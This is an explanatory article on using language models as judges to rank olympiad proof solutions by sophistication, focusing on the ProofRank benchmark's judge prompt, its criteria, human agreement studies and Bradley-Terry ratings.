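# Can language models rank proofs by sophistication, and how does that relate to correctness?

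## Why judge proofs on more than correctness

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from accepted facts to a new statement. It is correct if each step follows and no necessary step is missing. Two correct proofs of the same statement can still require very different knowledge, since one may use only school arithmetic while the other relies on a theorem that took mathematicians three and a half centuries to prove. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write correct proofs in large numbers. Researchers have also started using language models to compare those proofs, including by sophistication.

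Sophistication here means the conceptual difficulty of a solution. It has three parts: ingenuity (how non-obvious the key idea is), tool specialisation (how advanced or little known the theorems and techniques are), and integration of ideas (how hard it is to link the separate concepts the solution combines).

### Correct proofs that differ

For example, the cube root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction p/q equals it. The usual proof starts from the assumption that some fraction p/q in lowest terms does equal it. Cubing gives p³ = 2q³, so p³ is even, and so is p. Substituting p = 2k gives 8k³ = 2q³, or 4k³ = q³, so q is even too. But the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms cannot both be even, so no such fraction exists.

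The Volokh Conspiracy's blog post *Using a sledgehammer to kill a mosquito* presents this kind of argument alongside a much stranger one, which rewrites p³ = 2q³ as q³ + q³ = p³. By Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, no positive whole numbers satisfy an equation of that form, so the proof is complete. It is valid only if Wiles's argument doesn't assume the result being proved. One mathematician objected that it effectively does, because an early step in the argument for Fermat's theorem repeats the even-and-odd reasoning in disguise. The blog's author decided that the proof wasn't truly circular, but that using the theorem didn't really offer a new approach to the problem. In *ⁿ√2 is irrational for n ≥ 3 (proof using Fermat's last theorem)*, matte (2013), a contributor to the online encyclopedia PlanetMath, credits the trick to W. H. Schultz and calls the proof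 pathological because it gives no information about why the result holds.

The Fermat proof is shorter than the ordinary one and needs less calculation, but its main tool is far more advanced. Sophistication therefore differs from length and labour. It also differs from merit, since hardly anyone would choose this proof for a textbook.

Advanced tools are only one source of difficulty. Wagon (1987) gathered fourteen proofs that if a large rectangle is tiled by smaller ones, each with at least one side of whole-number length, then the large rectangle also has such a side. One proof integrates e^(2πi(x+y)) over every tile. The integral over a rectangle is zero exactly when at least one side is a whole number, so the tiles contribute zero in total, and the large rectangle must have a whole-number side. Another proof uses only counting. It puts one corner of the large rectangle at the origin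 and marks every tile corner whose coordinates are both whole numbers. Each tile has an even number of marked corners, so the total over all tiles is even. Each marked point is a corner of two or four tiles, unless it is a corner of the large rectangle, in which case it belongs to only one. The origin adds one to the total, so another corner of the large rectangle must be marked, which means the rectangle has a whole-number side.

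The integral requires university mathematics, while the counting argument requires only odd and even numbers, though few readers would think of it. Which is more sophisticated depends on how much weight a reader gives to unfamiliar tools versus unexpected ideas.

### Why the question came up

Until recently, language models struggled to produce even one correct proof. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested several leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and expert human graders gave the best model about a quarter of the marks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. According to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and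 Unified Scaling* (2026), the model SU-01 also scored 35 on the 2026 USA olympiad when given extra computing time for each problem, ten points above the gold-medal threshold.

Models went further on the 2026 IMO. In the tests described in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem under a marking scheme that gave no credit for a proof missing an essential step. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that downloadable models reached the gold threshold of 30 points, working entirely in ordinary mathematical prose. Correctness still separates strong models from weaker ones. In the AutoFyn tests, models below the top tier failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs as agents. But a correctness score cannot distinguish between two models that both earn full marks.

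The score also doesn't show what a proof is like to read. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) graded model solutions to the 2026 USA olympiad and found that many models attempted the two geometry problems with pages of brute-force algebra. A complete solution of that kind earns the same seven points as a few lines of classical geometry.

### What a correct proof can lack

The art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao make the fullest case for judging proofs on more than correctness in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026). They write that "validity is only one component of value." Before checking any single step, they argue, an experienced mathematician forms an early impression of whether an argument is convincing, which they call its "smell." Part of a good smell is a sense of explanation, meaning that the reader can tell why the conclusion holds, which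 steps matter most, and which are new or routine. This also helps with correctness, because one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but a reader who understands the strategy can often repair a local slip without giving up the proof.

Human authors tend to supply this explanation as they write. Klowden and Tao worry that an AI system trained on formal correctness alone would leave it out and produce "odorless" proofs that pass every check but teach the reader very little. They point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose software-verified solutions to 2024 IMO problems contained redundant or inexplicable steps. They suggest more such proofs are likely because developers can easily train a model on anything a machine can verify, and a machine can verify a deduction far more easily than it can measure motivation or insight.

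Tao returned to this theme at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, warning about 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, possibly not even the people who prompted the AI to write them (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

Some philosophers go further. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that correctness is not what gives a proof its value as a source of knowledge, and offers examples of failed proofs that turned out to be exceptionally fruitful. That may well be right about the history of mathematics, but it is less suitable as a principle for comparing answers to competition problems, where a wrong argument is more likely to mislead a student than to open a new field. One can accept Klowden and Tao's point and still insist on correctness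 first.

Sophistication is also narrower than the value they have in mind, and sometimes at odds with it. The Fermat proof of the cube-root fact uses very advanced machinery but doesn't explain why the fact is true. A ranking by sophistication describes proofs, but whether a more sophisticated proof is better depends on the reader. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. A reviewer short of time wants familiar techniques because they are quicker to verify. A researcher looking for less standard ideas may prefer unfamiliar ones. A teacher needs a solution the student can follow, and even an elegant geometry proof doesn't help an eleven-year-old if it uses complex numbers.

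### Judges, scores and comparisons

Mathematicians have little time to do all this comparing themselves. For a recent test of AI systems on research-level problems, paid experts gathered at Harvard for two days of intensive grading. One person involved called the work painful and thankless in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Comparing hundreds of solutions by a dozen models, two at a time, would take far longer.

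The usual substitute is a judge, a language model that evaluates text, here written solutions to mathematics problems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to choose between chatbot answers to open-ended questions, and compared its choices with thousands of human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

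It was much worse at grading mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten mathematics questions with pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as right. Sometimes it could solve the problem on its own but was misled by the answers it was given. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to six, and supplying a reference solution cut them to three. These results come from a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model that judges general preferences well may not judge mathematics well.

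In absolute scoring, a judge gives a single solution a mark, say from 0 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it decides which of two solutions to the same problem has more of some quality, or calls a tie. Absolute scoring requires fewer judgments. Thirteen solutions to one problem need 13 marks, whereas comparing every pair takes 78 verdicts, and the gap widens with more solutions. But Zheng and colleagues noted that separate marks can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge is replaced by a different model.

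Another reason to compare proofs for sophistication is that the quality has no natural unit. It is easy to see that the Fermat proof uses more advanced tools than the even-and-odd proof, but hard to say whether it deserves an eight or a nine. However, a comparison doesn't establish how sophisticated either proof is, so the winner of a pair may still be quite elementary.

### ProofRank

The largest body of evidence on such judging comes from ProofRank, a benchmark that Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck, Dimitar Dimitrov and Martin Vechev first posted in May 2026 and extended with newer models that November. It compares 13 main models on 382 competition problems, using five measures. Conciseness is how well a solution avoids unnecessary text, and computational ease is how little calculation and symbol tracking it demands. Cognitive simplicity is how accessible its techniques and ideas are, so a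 high rating means low sophistication. Diversity is how much a model's solutions to one problem vary, and adaptivity is how well the model can follow a technique that the user specifies. The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run and which is also one of the 13 models being compared.

All 382 are final-answer problems, meaning each has one definite answer, such as a number, that a grader can compare with the known one. A typical one is to find the largest number of rooks that fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. The answer is 8096, and two of the models reached it in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash counted the rooks at the ends of rows and those at the ends of columns, then subtracted the overlap. Step-3.5-Flash used the fact that the border has 8096 cells and each interior rook forces a different border cell to stay empty, so moving rooks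 inward can't raise the total.

Checking the final answer cannot distinguish these two solutions from each other or from a lucky guess. Petrov and colleagues therefore also require a complete justification before comparing a solution with others. They had considered using problems that ask for a proof, but the models they could afford to use as checkers were either too inaccurate or biased towards some of the competitors.

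The problems include 241 from IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of olympiad-style questions recast to have a single answer each. The rest come from American contests held in 2025 and 2026 and from sets chosen because they are hard for models. The team dropped the opening problems of the contests, which seemed too easy to produce distinguishable solutions, and kept only problems with a public human solution. The sample is therefore hard school-level competition mathematics, and the results may differ for research proofs. None of the 13 models is from Anthropic.

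The models' accuracy ranges from 29% to 93%, so correctness still distinguishes them quite well on these problems. The reason to add a second measurement is that correctness can't distinguish two models on a problem both have solved. Whether a ranking by sophistication would be useful there depends on three questions. Can the judge assess the ideas in a solution rather than its length or layout? Do people who read the same pairs agree with its verdicts? Is a model's place in the ranking related to how often its proofs are correct?

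## The instructions that define sophistication

ProofRank's working definition of sophistication is its prompt, the written instructions that the judge receives with every pair of solutions. The ranking can reflect ideas alone only if the prompt separates them from length and layout. Petrov and colleagues published the full prompt, which is more than a thousand words long. It uses the term "ideological complexity" to mean the complexity of the ideas.

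### What the judge sees and returns

The judge sees the problem and two solutions, labelled 1 and 2. The prompt doesn't include the known answer, a human solution for reference, or the names of the models that wrote the two solutions. The judge must decide which solution is more complex for "a technically competent reader". It must not solve the problem, rederive steps to check them, or fill in anything a solution leaves out.

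The judge must write a paragraph on each solution, citing one to three phrases in the text as evidence, and then a paragraph contrasting the two. It then gives its confidence (high, medium or low) and ends with a verdict of 1 or 2 for the more complex solution, or 0 for a tie. Because ProofRank reports cognitive simplicity, a verdict of 1 counts against the model that wrote Solution 1.

The verdict depends on three criteria. Ingenuity covers the key move, such as an unusual substitution, a clever construction, an invariant (a quantity that stays the same however the situation changes), or turning an equation in whole numbers into a question about geometry. Tool specialisation covers theorems and techniques that few people meet outside competitions or university mathematics. The prompt lists many examples, including generating functions, which encode a sequence of numbers as the coefficients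 of a single algebraic expression. Integration of ideas covers how many separate concepts a solution has to combine and how many stages its strategy has. Splitting a proof into cases adds to integration only if the cases need different ideas.

The judge must ignore length, the number of steps, dense notation and tedious arithmetic. A short proof that rests on a deep theorem can therefore be more complex than a long one that mostly expands brackets. This rule is harder to apply in geometry, because the prompt lists complex numbers and barycentric coordinates among its specialised tools, but solvers often use them to turn a geometry problem into routine algebra, which the judge is supposed to rate low.

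### Taking a solution at its word

The instructions also bar the judge from considering correctness, rigour or gaps. A wrong solution could therefore earn a high rating for cognitive simplicity just because its argument is simple. To prevent this, Petrov and colleagues apply the correctness filter, which checks the answer and its justification, before any comparison.

The judge assesses what a solution "claims to use" without checking whether the cited theorems apply, and it may count an unexplained citation of a deep theorem as high complexity. For example, the cube root of 2 can be proved irrational using Fermat's Last Theorem. The judge could give this proof full credit for advanced machinery without considering whether the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem already relies on the cube root of 2 being irrational. Leaving out verification simplifies the judge's task, but a solution might then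 be ranked as more sophisticated for naming a theorem it hardly needs.

The models that write the solutions are instructed to cite only well-known results, roughly those famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and to avoid results from research papers that school or early university courses wouldn't teach. That should keep most research-level techniques out of the comparison, so the solutions probably draw on a narrower range than the judge's list of examples suggests.

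The judge may call a tie only if the two solutions are almost equally complex, use nearly the same method, are too vague to assess, or have advantages that are hard to compare. For example, one solution might apply a deep theorem in a single step while the other combines several moderately advanced ideas. Doubt about whether a solution is correct is not a reason for a tie. The rules on vagueness are slightly inconsistent, since one rule requires both solutions to be vague and another requires only one of them to be.

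### Computation, elegance and insight

Petrov and colleagues also had people compare pairs of solutions, partly to check the judge. These annotators received a much shorter version of the same definition. They had to choose the solution with the less obvious idea, the more advanced tools or the harder combination of ideas, while ignoring notation and calculation. They also compared the solutions on verbosity, computational load, elegance and insightfulness, which makes it possible to see how sophistication differs from those qualities.

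Computational load is the time a reader needs to follow a solution line by line. Undefined symbols, shifting notation and long chains of routine steps add to it, but clever ideas don't. For example, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 both used coordinates to find an angle in an isosceles triangle. GLM-5 placed the origin at the corner where the equal sides meet. Qwen3.5 placed it at the midpoint of the opposite side, which saved a lot of algebra by using the triangle's symmetry. Both annotators judged GLM-5's solution higher in computational load but called a tie on conceptual complexity.

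Elegance overlaps more with sophistication. The annotators' instructions describe an elegant proof as clean and unified, with a trick or symmetry that avoids heavy calculation and produces an "aha" moment. The judge's description of ingenuity also mentions an "aha" step. But if two proofs seem equally elegant, the annotators should prefer the one with fewer moving parts, whereas a proof is more sophisticated if it has more ideas to fit together.

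An insightful proof shows why a result holds and gives the reader something to reuse. The definitions of insight and sophistication conflict on one point, because applying a theorem as a "black box" with little explanation counts against insight but may count towards sophistication, as with the Fermat proof.

The annotators' verdicts show no fixed relationship between these qualities. On the rook problem, both annotators found Gemini 3 Flash's counting argument more complex and more computationally demanding, but preferred Step-3.5-Flash's border argument for elegance and insight. Another problem was to find every whole number k such that 2k³ has exactly 2k divisors. One annotator found Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution more complex, elegant and insightful than GLM-5's. The other also found it more elegant, but rated the two equal in complexity and insight.

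Across the annotated pairs, Petrov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between computational ease and elegance, and 0.28 between cognitive simplicity and insight. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two qualities always rise together, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.) The annotators chose the *more* complex and *more* demanding solution, and Petrov and colleagues don't state whether they reversed those answers to match the names of the measures. They probably did, because otherwise the first figure would mean that heavier computation went with greater elegance, contrary to the definition the annotators were using. If they did, solutions with simpler ideas were slightly more likely to seem insightful. Either way, a correlation of 0.28 means that cognitive simplicity and insight share only about 8% of their variation, so neither can be used to measure the other.

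### Three proofs about prime numbers

The following comparison applies the three criteria to well-known proofs that there are infinitely many primes. It is a constructed example and doesn't come from ProofRank.

Euclid's proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the result has one that isn't on the list.

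Euler's proof assumes that there are only finitely many primes. For each prime p, the infinite series 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … has a finite sum. Every positive whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying the series for all the primes together gives a sum that contains 1/n exactly once for each positive whole number n. This sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. That is a contradiction, because a product of finitely many finite numbers is finite.

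Furstenberg's proof uses topology, which starts from a choice of which sets to call "open". A set is closed if everything outside it forms an open set, and joining finitely many closed sets gives another closed set. Furstenberg calls a set of integers open if it is empty or made up of arithmetic progressions that run forever in both directions, such as …, −4, 1, 6, 11, …, so every open set is empty or infinite. The multiples of a prime p form a closed set, because the remaining integers make up p − 1 other progressions. If there were only finitely many primes, all their multiples together would form a closed set, and the integers left over would form an open one. But the only integers with no prime factor are 1 and −1, and a set of two numbers can't be open, so there must be infinitely many primes.

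One reasonable assessment looks like this:

| Proof | Ingenuity | Tool specialisation | Integration of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | One clever construction, now very familiar | Lowest: division and prime factors | Lowest: a single short argument |
| Euler | High: turns a question about primes into one about a sum | Middle: infinite series | Highest: combines unique factorisation with the behaviour of infinite sums |
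| Furstenberg | Highest: treats the integers as a topological space | Highest: topology, though only its basic definitions | Middle: one translation, then a short deduction |

Euclid's proof comes last on two criteria. Its place on the third depends on whether the judge considers how surprising the construction is or how familiar it has become. Choosing between Euler and Furstenberg is harder because the prompt gives no weights, so judges could follow the instructions and still reach different verdicts. A judge would choose Furstenberg if it weighted ingenuity or tools most heavily, and Euler if it weighted integration most heavily. It might also call a tie if it decided that the advantages were too different to compare.

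The example also shows what it means to judge a solution's claimed method. Furstenberg's proof is written in the language of topology, but its argument depends on a repeating pattern. Let P be the product of all the primes on a supposedly complete list. Adding P to an integer doesn't change which of those primes divide it. None of them divides 1, so none divides 1 + P, which is the number Euclid constructed. The judge could fairly call Furstenberg's proof much more sophisticated than Euclid's even though both rely on the same arithmetic.

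The same difficulty arises with real solutions. GLM-5 solved the rook problem with much the same border argument as Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5.4 instead gave each rook a "defect", equal to 3 minus the number of rooks it attacks, and added up the defects. The two annotators disagreed about which solution was conceptually more complex. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being hard in different ways.

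Petrov and colleagues had earlier tried a rubric that largely avoided the need for weights. The judge identified the most challenging concept in a single solution and graded the background it required, from middle school to advanced research. This rubric would probably rank Furstenberg's proof first and Euclid's last, but it would give Euler's no credit for connecting two areas of mathematics. They abandoned it because models struggled to apply its levels consistently and fixed rules missed too many cases. The pairwise prompt handles more kinds of difficulty but leaves the judge to decide how to weigh them.

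### One quality or several?

The missing weights might not matter much if mathematicians already thought of sophistication as a single quality, since a judge could rely on a shared sense of the word. The best evidence on this comes from *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014). Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of words whose ratings tend to rise and fall together.

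Inglis and Aberdein found four dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. They set aside a fifth group of words, such as "careless" and "crude", because hardly anyone thought these described their chosen proof. The four dimensions were almost independent, so knowing that a mathematician found a proof intricate gave little indication of whether they found it beautiful.

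ProofRank's idea of sophistication doesn't match any of the four dimensions. "Ingenious" has a loading (a measure of how closely a word follows a dimension) of 0.78 on aesthetics and only 0.12 on intricacy. "Deep" and "profound" also belong to aesthetics. "Difficult" belongs mainly to intricacy, with a loading of 0.64, as do "dense" (0.64) and "tedious" (0.54). ProofRank therefore combines ingenuity with conceptual difficulty, which are mostly separate in mathematicians' ratings. It also tries to separate difficulty from density and tedium, although the three go together in the ratings. Tool specialisation is harder to place because none of the 80 adjectives clearly describes a proof that relies on advanced theorems.

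The concept can still be useful. A teacher choosing a solution for a class may well want to know about unfamiliar theorems and unexpected ideas together, and has good reason to consider tedious algebra separately. But ProofRank combines several qualities into its measure of sophistication, and a different mix of the same qualities could produce a different ranking.

The study also gives evidence against using cognitive simplicity as a measure of beauty. The correlation between "simple" and "beautiful" was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although many mathematicians and philosophers have linked the two. "Ingenious" and "beautiful" had a correlation of 0.60. If anything, mathematicians are more likely to find beauty in ingenuity, which lowers a proof's cognitive simplicity rating.

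### Do mathematicians agree?

Because each participant had chosen a different proof, that study couldn't show whether two mathematicians would describe the same proof in the same way. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, therefore gave 112 mathematicians a single proof to rate. The proof, from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs chosen for their brilliance, shows that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them (the Sylvester–Gallai theorem). It starts with the closest point and line that don't touch, among all lines through at least two of the points. If that line contained three of the points, another point and line would be closer still.

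The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions. The aesthetics score combined ratings for "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", so it came close to measuring ingenuity. About 60% of participants placed the proof below the midpoint of that scale and about 32% above it, even though the book's authors had called it "simply the best". Intricacy seems to have been less divisive. Inglis and Aberdein sorted the participants into three groups by similarity of opinion. The groups differed sharply on aesthetics, but the average intricacy rating was low in all three. This suggests ingenuity may be the hardest part of sophistication to judge consistently, although the evidence comes from only one proof.

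Neither research field nor career stage reliably predicted the ratings. Petrov and colleagues accept that what counts as simple depends on the reader, and they suggest collecting separate comparisons from school students, teachers, competition coaches and researchers. Those groups would probably differ from one another, but if professional mathematicians disagree this much for reasons that have little to do with their background, dividing readers by background won't remove all the disagreement.

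Other evidence is more encouraging for pairwise comparison. In *Do mathematicians agree about mathematical beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2024) used comparative judgement, a form of pairwise comparison, to study British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. They found agreement about beauty both within and across these groups. The two results may be compatible, because two people can give the same proof very different marks when one is a harsher marker, yet still put a set of proofs in the same order. Comparisons remove that source of disagreement, which supports ProofRank's choice of method, though the study concerned beauty rather than sophistication.

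Some agreement about beauty may also come from reputation. *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, by Inglis and Aberdein, describes an experiment in which mathematicians' opinions of a proof's aesthetic qualities tended to move towards the opinions of others. This could affect comparisons of famous arguments, such as Euclid's and Furstenberg's, more than comparisons of language models' new solutions, which have no reputation.

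Sa's doctoral thesis concludes that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what beauty consists of. The same could be true of sophistication. A judge and a mathematician might choose the same solution, one because it uses an unfamiliar theorem and the other because its idea is surprising, so matching verdicts wouldn't prove that they applied the three criteria in the same way.

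## From single verdicts to a ranking

ProofRank keeps the judge's choice from each comparison and discards the reasons. It combines thousands of these choices into one rating per model. The conclusions the ranking can support depend on how the team collected the choices and on the formula that turns them into ratings.

### Why ProofRank compares solutions

The rubric that Petrov and colleagues abandoned gave each solution an absolute score from 0 to 10. Its scores for cognitive simplicity matched their own choices between pairs of solutions only 66.1% of the time, while pairwise judging matched them 85.3% of the time. For computational ease, the figures were 66.7% for scoring and 82.1% for pairwise judging. Random guessing would match about 50% of the time, so the rubric got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

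Human annotators, like language models, had trouble with scores. Petrov and colleagues originally asked their annotators to rate each quality from 0 to 5, but the ratings were too noisy to support any conclusions.

Models tend to give the same few scores over and over, which makes the scores less useful. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 chatbot answers that a small OpenAI model had scored from 0 to 1. The model gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them, and its scores correlated at only 0.39 with those of a much stronger model. But when it gave two answers different scores, the stronger model ranked them the same way 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that such judges are more reliable for ordering answers than for measuring their quality.

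*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also repeated scores often, using only about 20 different values and giving identical scores to 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, it picked up differences that were missing from the scores. Repeated marks may explain part of the ProofRank rubric's poor result, because two solutions with the same mark count as a tie, and a tie earns at most half credit when the human annotator preferred one.

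Comparing solutions in pairs takes more calls to the judge than scoring each one, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Across all 382 problems, scoring every solution would take 4,966 calls and comparing every pair would take 29,796, though the correctness filter reduces both figures.

This also means that, for the price of 78 comparisons, the judge could have used the rubric to score each of 13 solutions six times. The rubric's 66.1% comes from one score per solution. Averaging six would give steadier scores and fewer exact ties. Averaging can't fix a rubric that overlooks some kinds of difficulty, but it might have narrowed the gap.

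As Sood points out, a verdict also doesn't distinguish a narrow win from an overwhelming one. A win for Furstenberg's proof over Euclid's counts the same as a win for a proof that differs from its rival only in using a slightly less familiar lemma. The judge's output includes its confidence, but the rating formula doesn't use it.

Sometimes the answers being compared may not really differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, too little to be statistically significant. When the same models had to pick a winner, their choices were often unstable. ProofRank's judge can call a tie, which should help, but its instructions discourage ties except in a few situations.

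### Choosing the best proof

Researchers have also compared the two methods on the related task of choosing the best of several proofs, where scoring sometimes does better. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts marked all 464 out of 7. The team then tested how well various automatic methods picked the best proof for each problem.

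The paper's own scorer, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times on each proof, and takes the median mark. The proofs it chose had an average expert mark of 4.14. Proofs chosen by a simple correct-or-incorrect verdict averaged 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the two. It also beat two kinds of tournament judged by o3, one that compared every pair of proofs and one that was a knockout. For 16 proofs, ProofGrader needs 80 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120 and a knockout takes 15.

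Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *The Open Proof Corpus*. (Three of the four ProofRank authors also worked on this study.) o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote eight proofs per problem and then judged them. Without selection, 26% of proofs were correct. Choosing by individual assessment raised this to 36%, and pairwise comparison raised it to 47%. The best method was a Swiss tournament, which pairs proofs with similar records, followed by the same kind of statistical model that ProofRank uses. Individual assessment stopped improving after about five proofs, while comparison kept improving with more.

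Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tried to settle the matter by running both methods on both sets of problems. They used two other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, ProofRank's judge. Which method did better depended on the model and the problems. The evidence is also limited because Ma and colleagues' set has only 29 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and only 14 had a proof worth at least six marks.

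The reference material may be one reason for the disagreement. For example, the marking scheme for a 2025 USA olympiad problem about polynomials gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for showing that two related polynomials lack the same term, two for deducing that a third has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero, and two for deriving a contradiction from this. A grader with that list mostly has to find the steps in the proof. When Ma and colleagues removed the marking scheme and the reference solution, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.68 points, and it also chose worse proofs.

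Other results make this explanation less convincing. Dekoninck and colleagues normally gave their judges no reference solution. Supplying one changed accuracy at recognising correct proofs by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, depending on the judge. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither a reference proof nor a marking scheme improved selection, whether by scoring or by comparison. The number of times each proof is scored may matter more. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged 32 scores per proof because accuracy kept improving up to about that point, and ProofGrader also combines several scores.

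These three studies conflict less with ProofRank because they concern correctness. A marking scheme can divide a correct proof into steps worth a fixed number of points, but no accepted scheme does this for sophistication. Ma and colleagues also found that o3's marks differed more from the experts' when it used a different marking scheme, so some of its success came from using the same scheme as the experts.

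The tasks also differ in how much of the ranking matters. To choose a proof, a method only has to get the top place right, and a knockout gives little information about the order of the losers. ProofRank has to place every model. It reasonably uses scoring to check correctness and comparison to rank. Its correctness filter examines solutions one at a time before the judge compares them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

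ProofRank turns its verdicts into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for its strength, written β (beta). If model 1's solution appears first and model 2's second, the chance that model 1 wins is:

P(model 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁ − β₂ + γ)))

On cognitive simplicity, a win means that the judge chose the solution as the *less* sophisticated one. The term γ (gamma) measures position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a solution because it appears first or second. When two models are equally strong, the one whose solution appears first wins half the time if γ is zero and 55% of the time if γ is 0.2. A negative γ favours the one that appears second.

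Petrov and colleagues randomise the order and estimate γ together with the strengths, so no model should gain much from its position. But they use only one γ for each measure, which can't correct a bias that is stronger for some pairs than for others.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Ignoring position, the odds that model 1 wins are e^(β₁ − β₂) to 1. If the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, then they must be 4 to 1 that A beats C, an 80% chance. This is a strong assumption, because it means that A's and C's results against B determine how often A should beat C.

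Petrov and colleagues estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. At the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each model as that model actually had. Winning 60% of comparisons against strong opponents earns a higher rating than winning 60% against weak ones.

A tie counts as half a win for each side. Suppose a judge compares two models 100 times, and one of them wins 50 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 30. Its total is 65, the same as if it had won 65 and lost 35. The ratings would be identical, although in the first case the judge chose that model in 71% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

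The last step converts strength to a more familiar-looking scale:

r = 400β + 1200

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every β leaves the predictions unchanged. The ratings of the 13 main models on cognitive simplicity average exactly 1200, so a rating of 1200 means only that a model is average for this group.

A large rating gap also doesn't mean a large difference in sophistication. A model whose solutions were always slightly simpler than another model's would win every comparison and have a very large lead. If its solutions were far simpler on half the problems and slightly more sophisticated on the other half, the two models would have equal ratings.

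### What a 242-point range means

Cognitive simplicity ratings range from 1096 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose solutions are the most sophisticated by this measure, to 1338 for GPT-5.4, whose solutions are the least. Dividing the 242-point gap by 400 gives a difference in β of 0.605, which the formula converts to a 65% chance that the judge will find GPT-5.4's solution simpler than Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

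Petrov and colleagues call the scale "Elo-style", after the chess rating system, but its points are smaller than Elo points. Elo uses powers of 10 where ProofRank uses powers of e (about 2.718), so one Elo point is worth about 2.3 ProofRank points. The whole range on cognitive simplicity is 242 ProofRank points, or about 105 Elo points. A chess player with a 242-point Elo lead would expect to score about 80%.

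| Rating gap | Where it occurs in ProofRank | Preference on ProofRank's scale | Expected score in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | For comparison | 56% | 64% |
| 242 | Full range, cognitive simplicity | 65% | 80% |
| 807 | Full range, computational ease | 88% | 99% |
| 1808 | Full range, conciseness | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The models therefore differ much less in sophistication than in how much calculation or unnecessary text they produce, at least by ProofRank's measures. The percentages are predicted from the fitted ratings, so actual results between two particular models could differ.

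Petrov and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of verdicts at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated every rating. They did this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratings run from 1313 to 1365 for GPT-5.4 and from 1070 to 1124 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of which verdicts were sampled. The nearest and furthest ends of the intervals correspond to a preference for GPT-5.4 of roughly 62% to 68%.

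The order in the middle is much less certain. Grok 4.1 Fast has a rating of 1184 and GLM-5 has 1182, and their intervals almost coincide.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because resampling individual verdicts treats them as independent even though one unusually complicated solution can affect the verdict in every pair that includes it. Sood warns about the same problem in his analysis, where each answer appears in many pairs. The intervals also don't account for bias in the judge. If the judge consistently rates solutions as more sophisticated because their notation is unfamiliar, that error will reappear in every resample.

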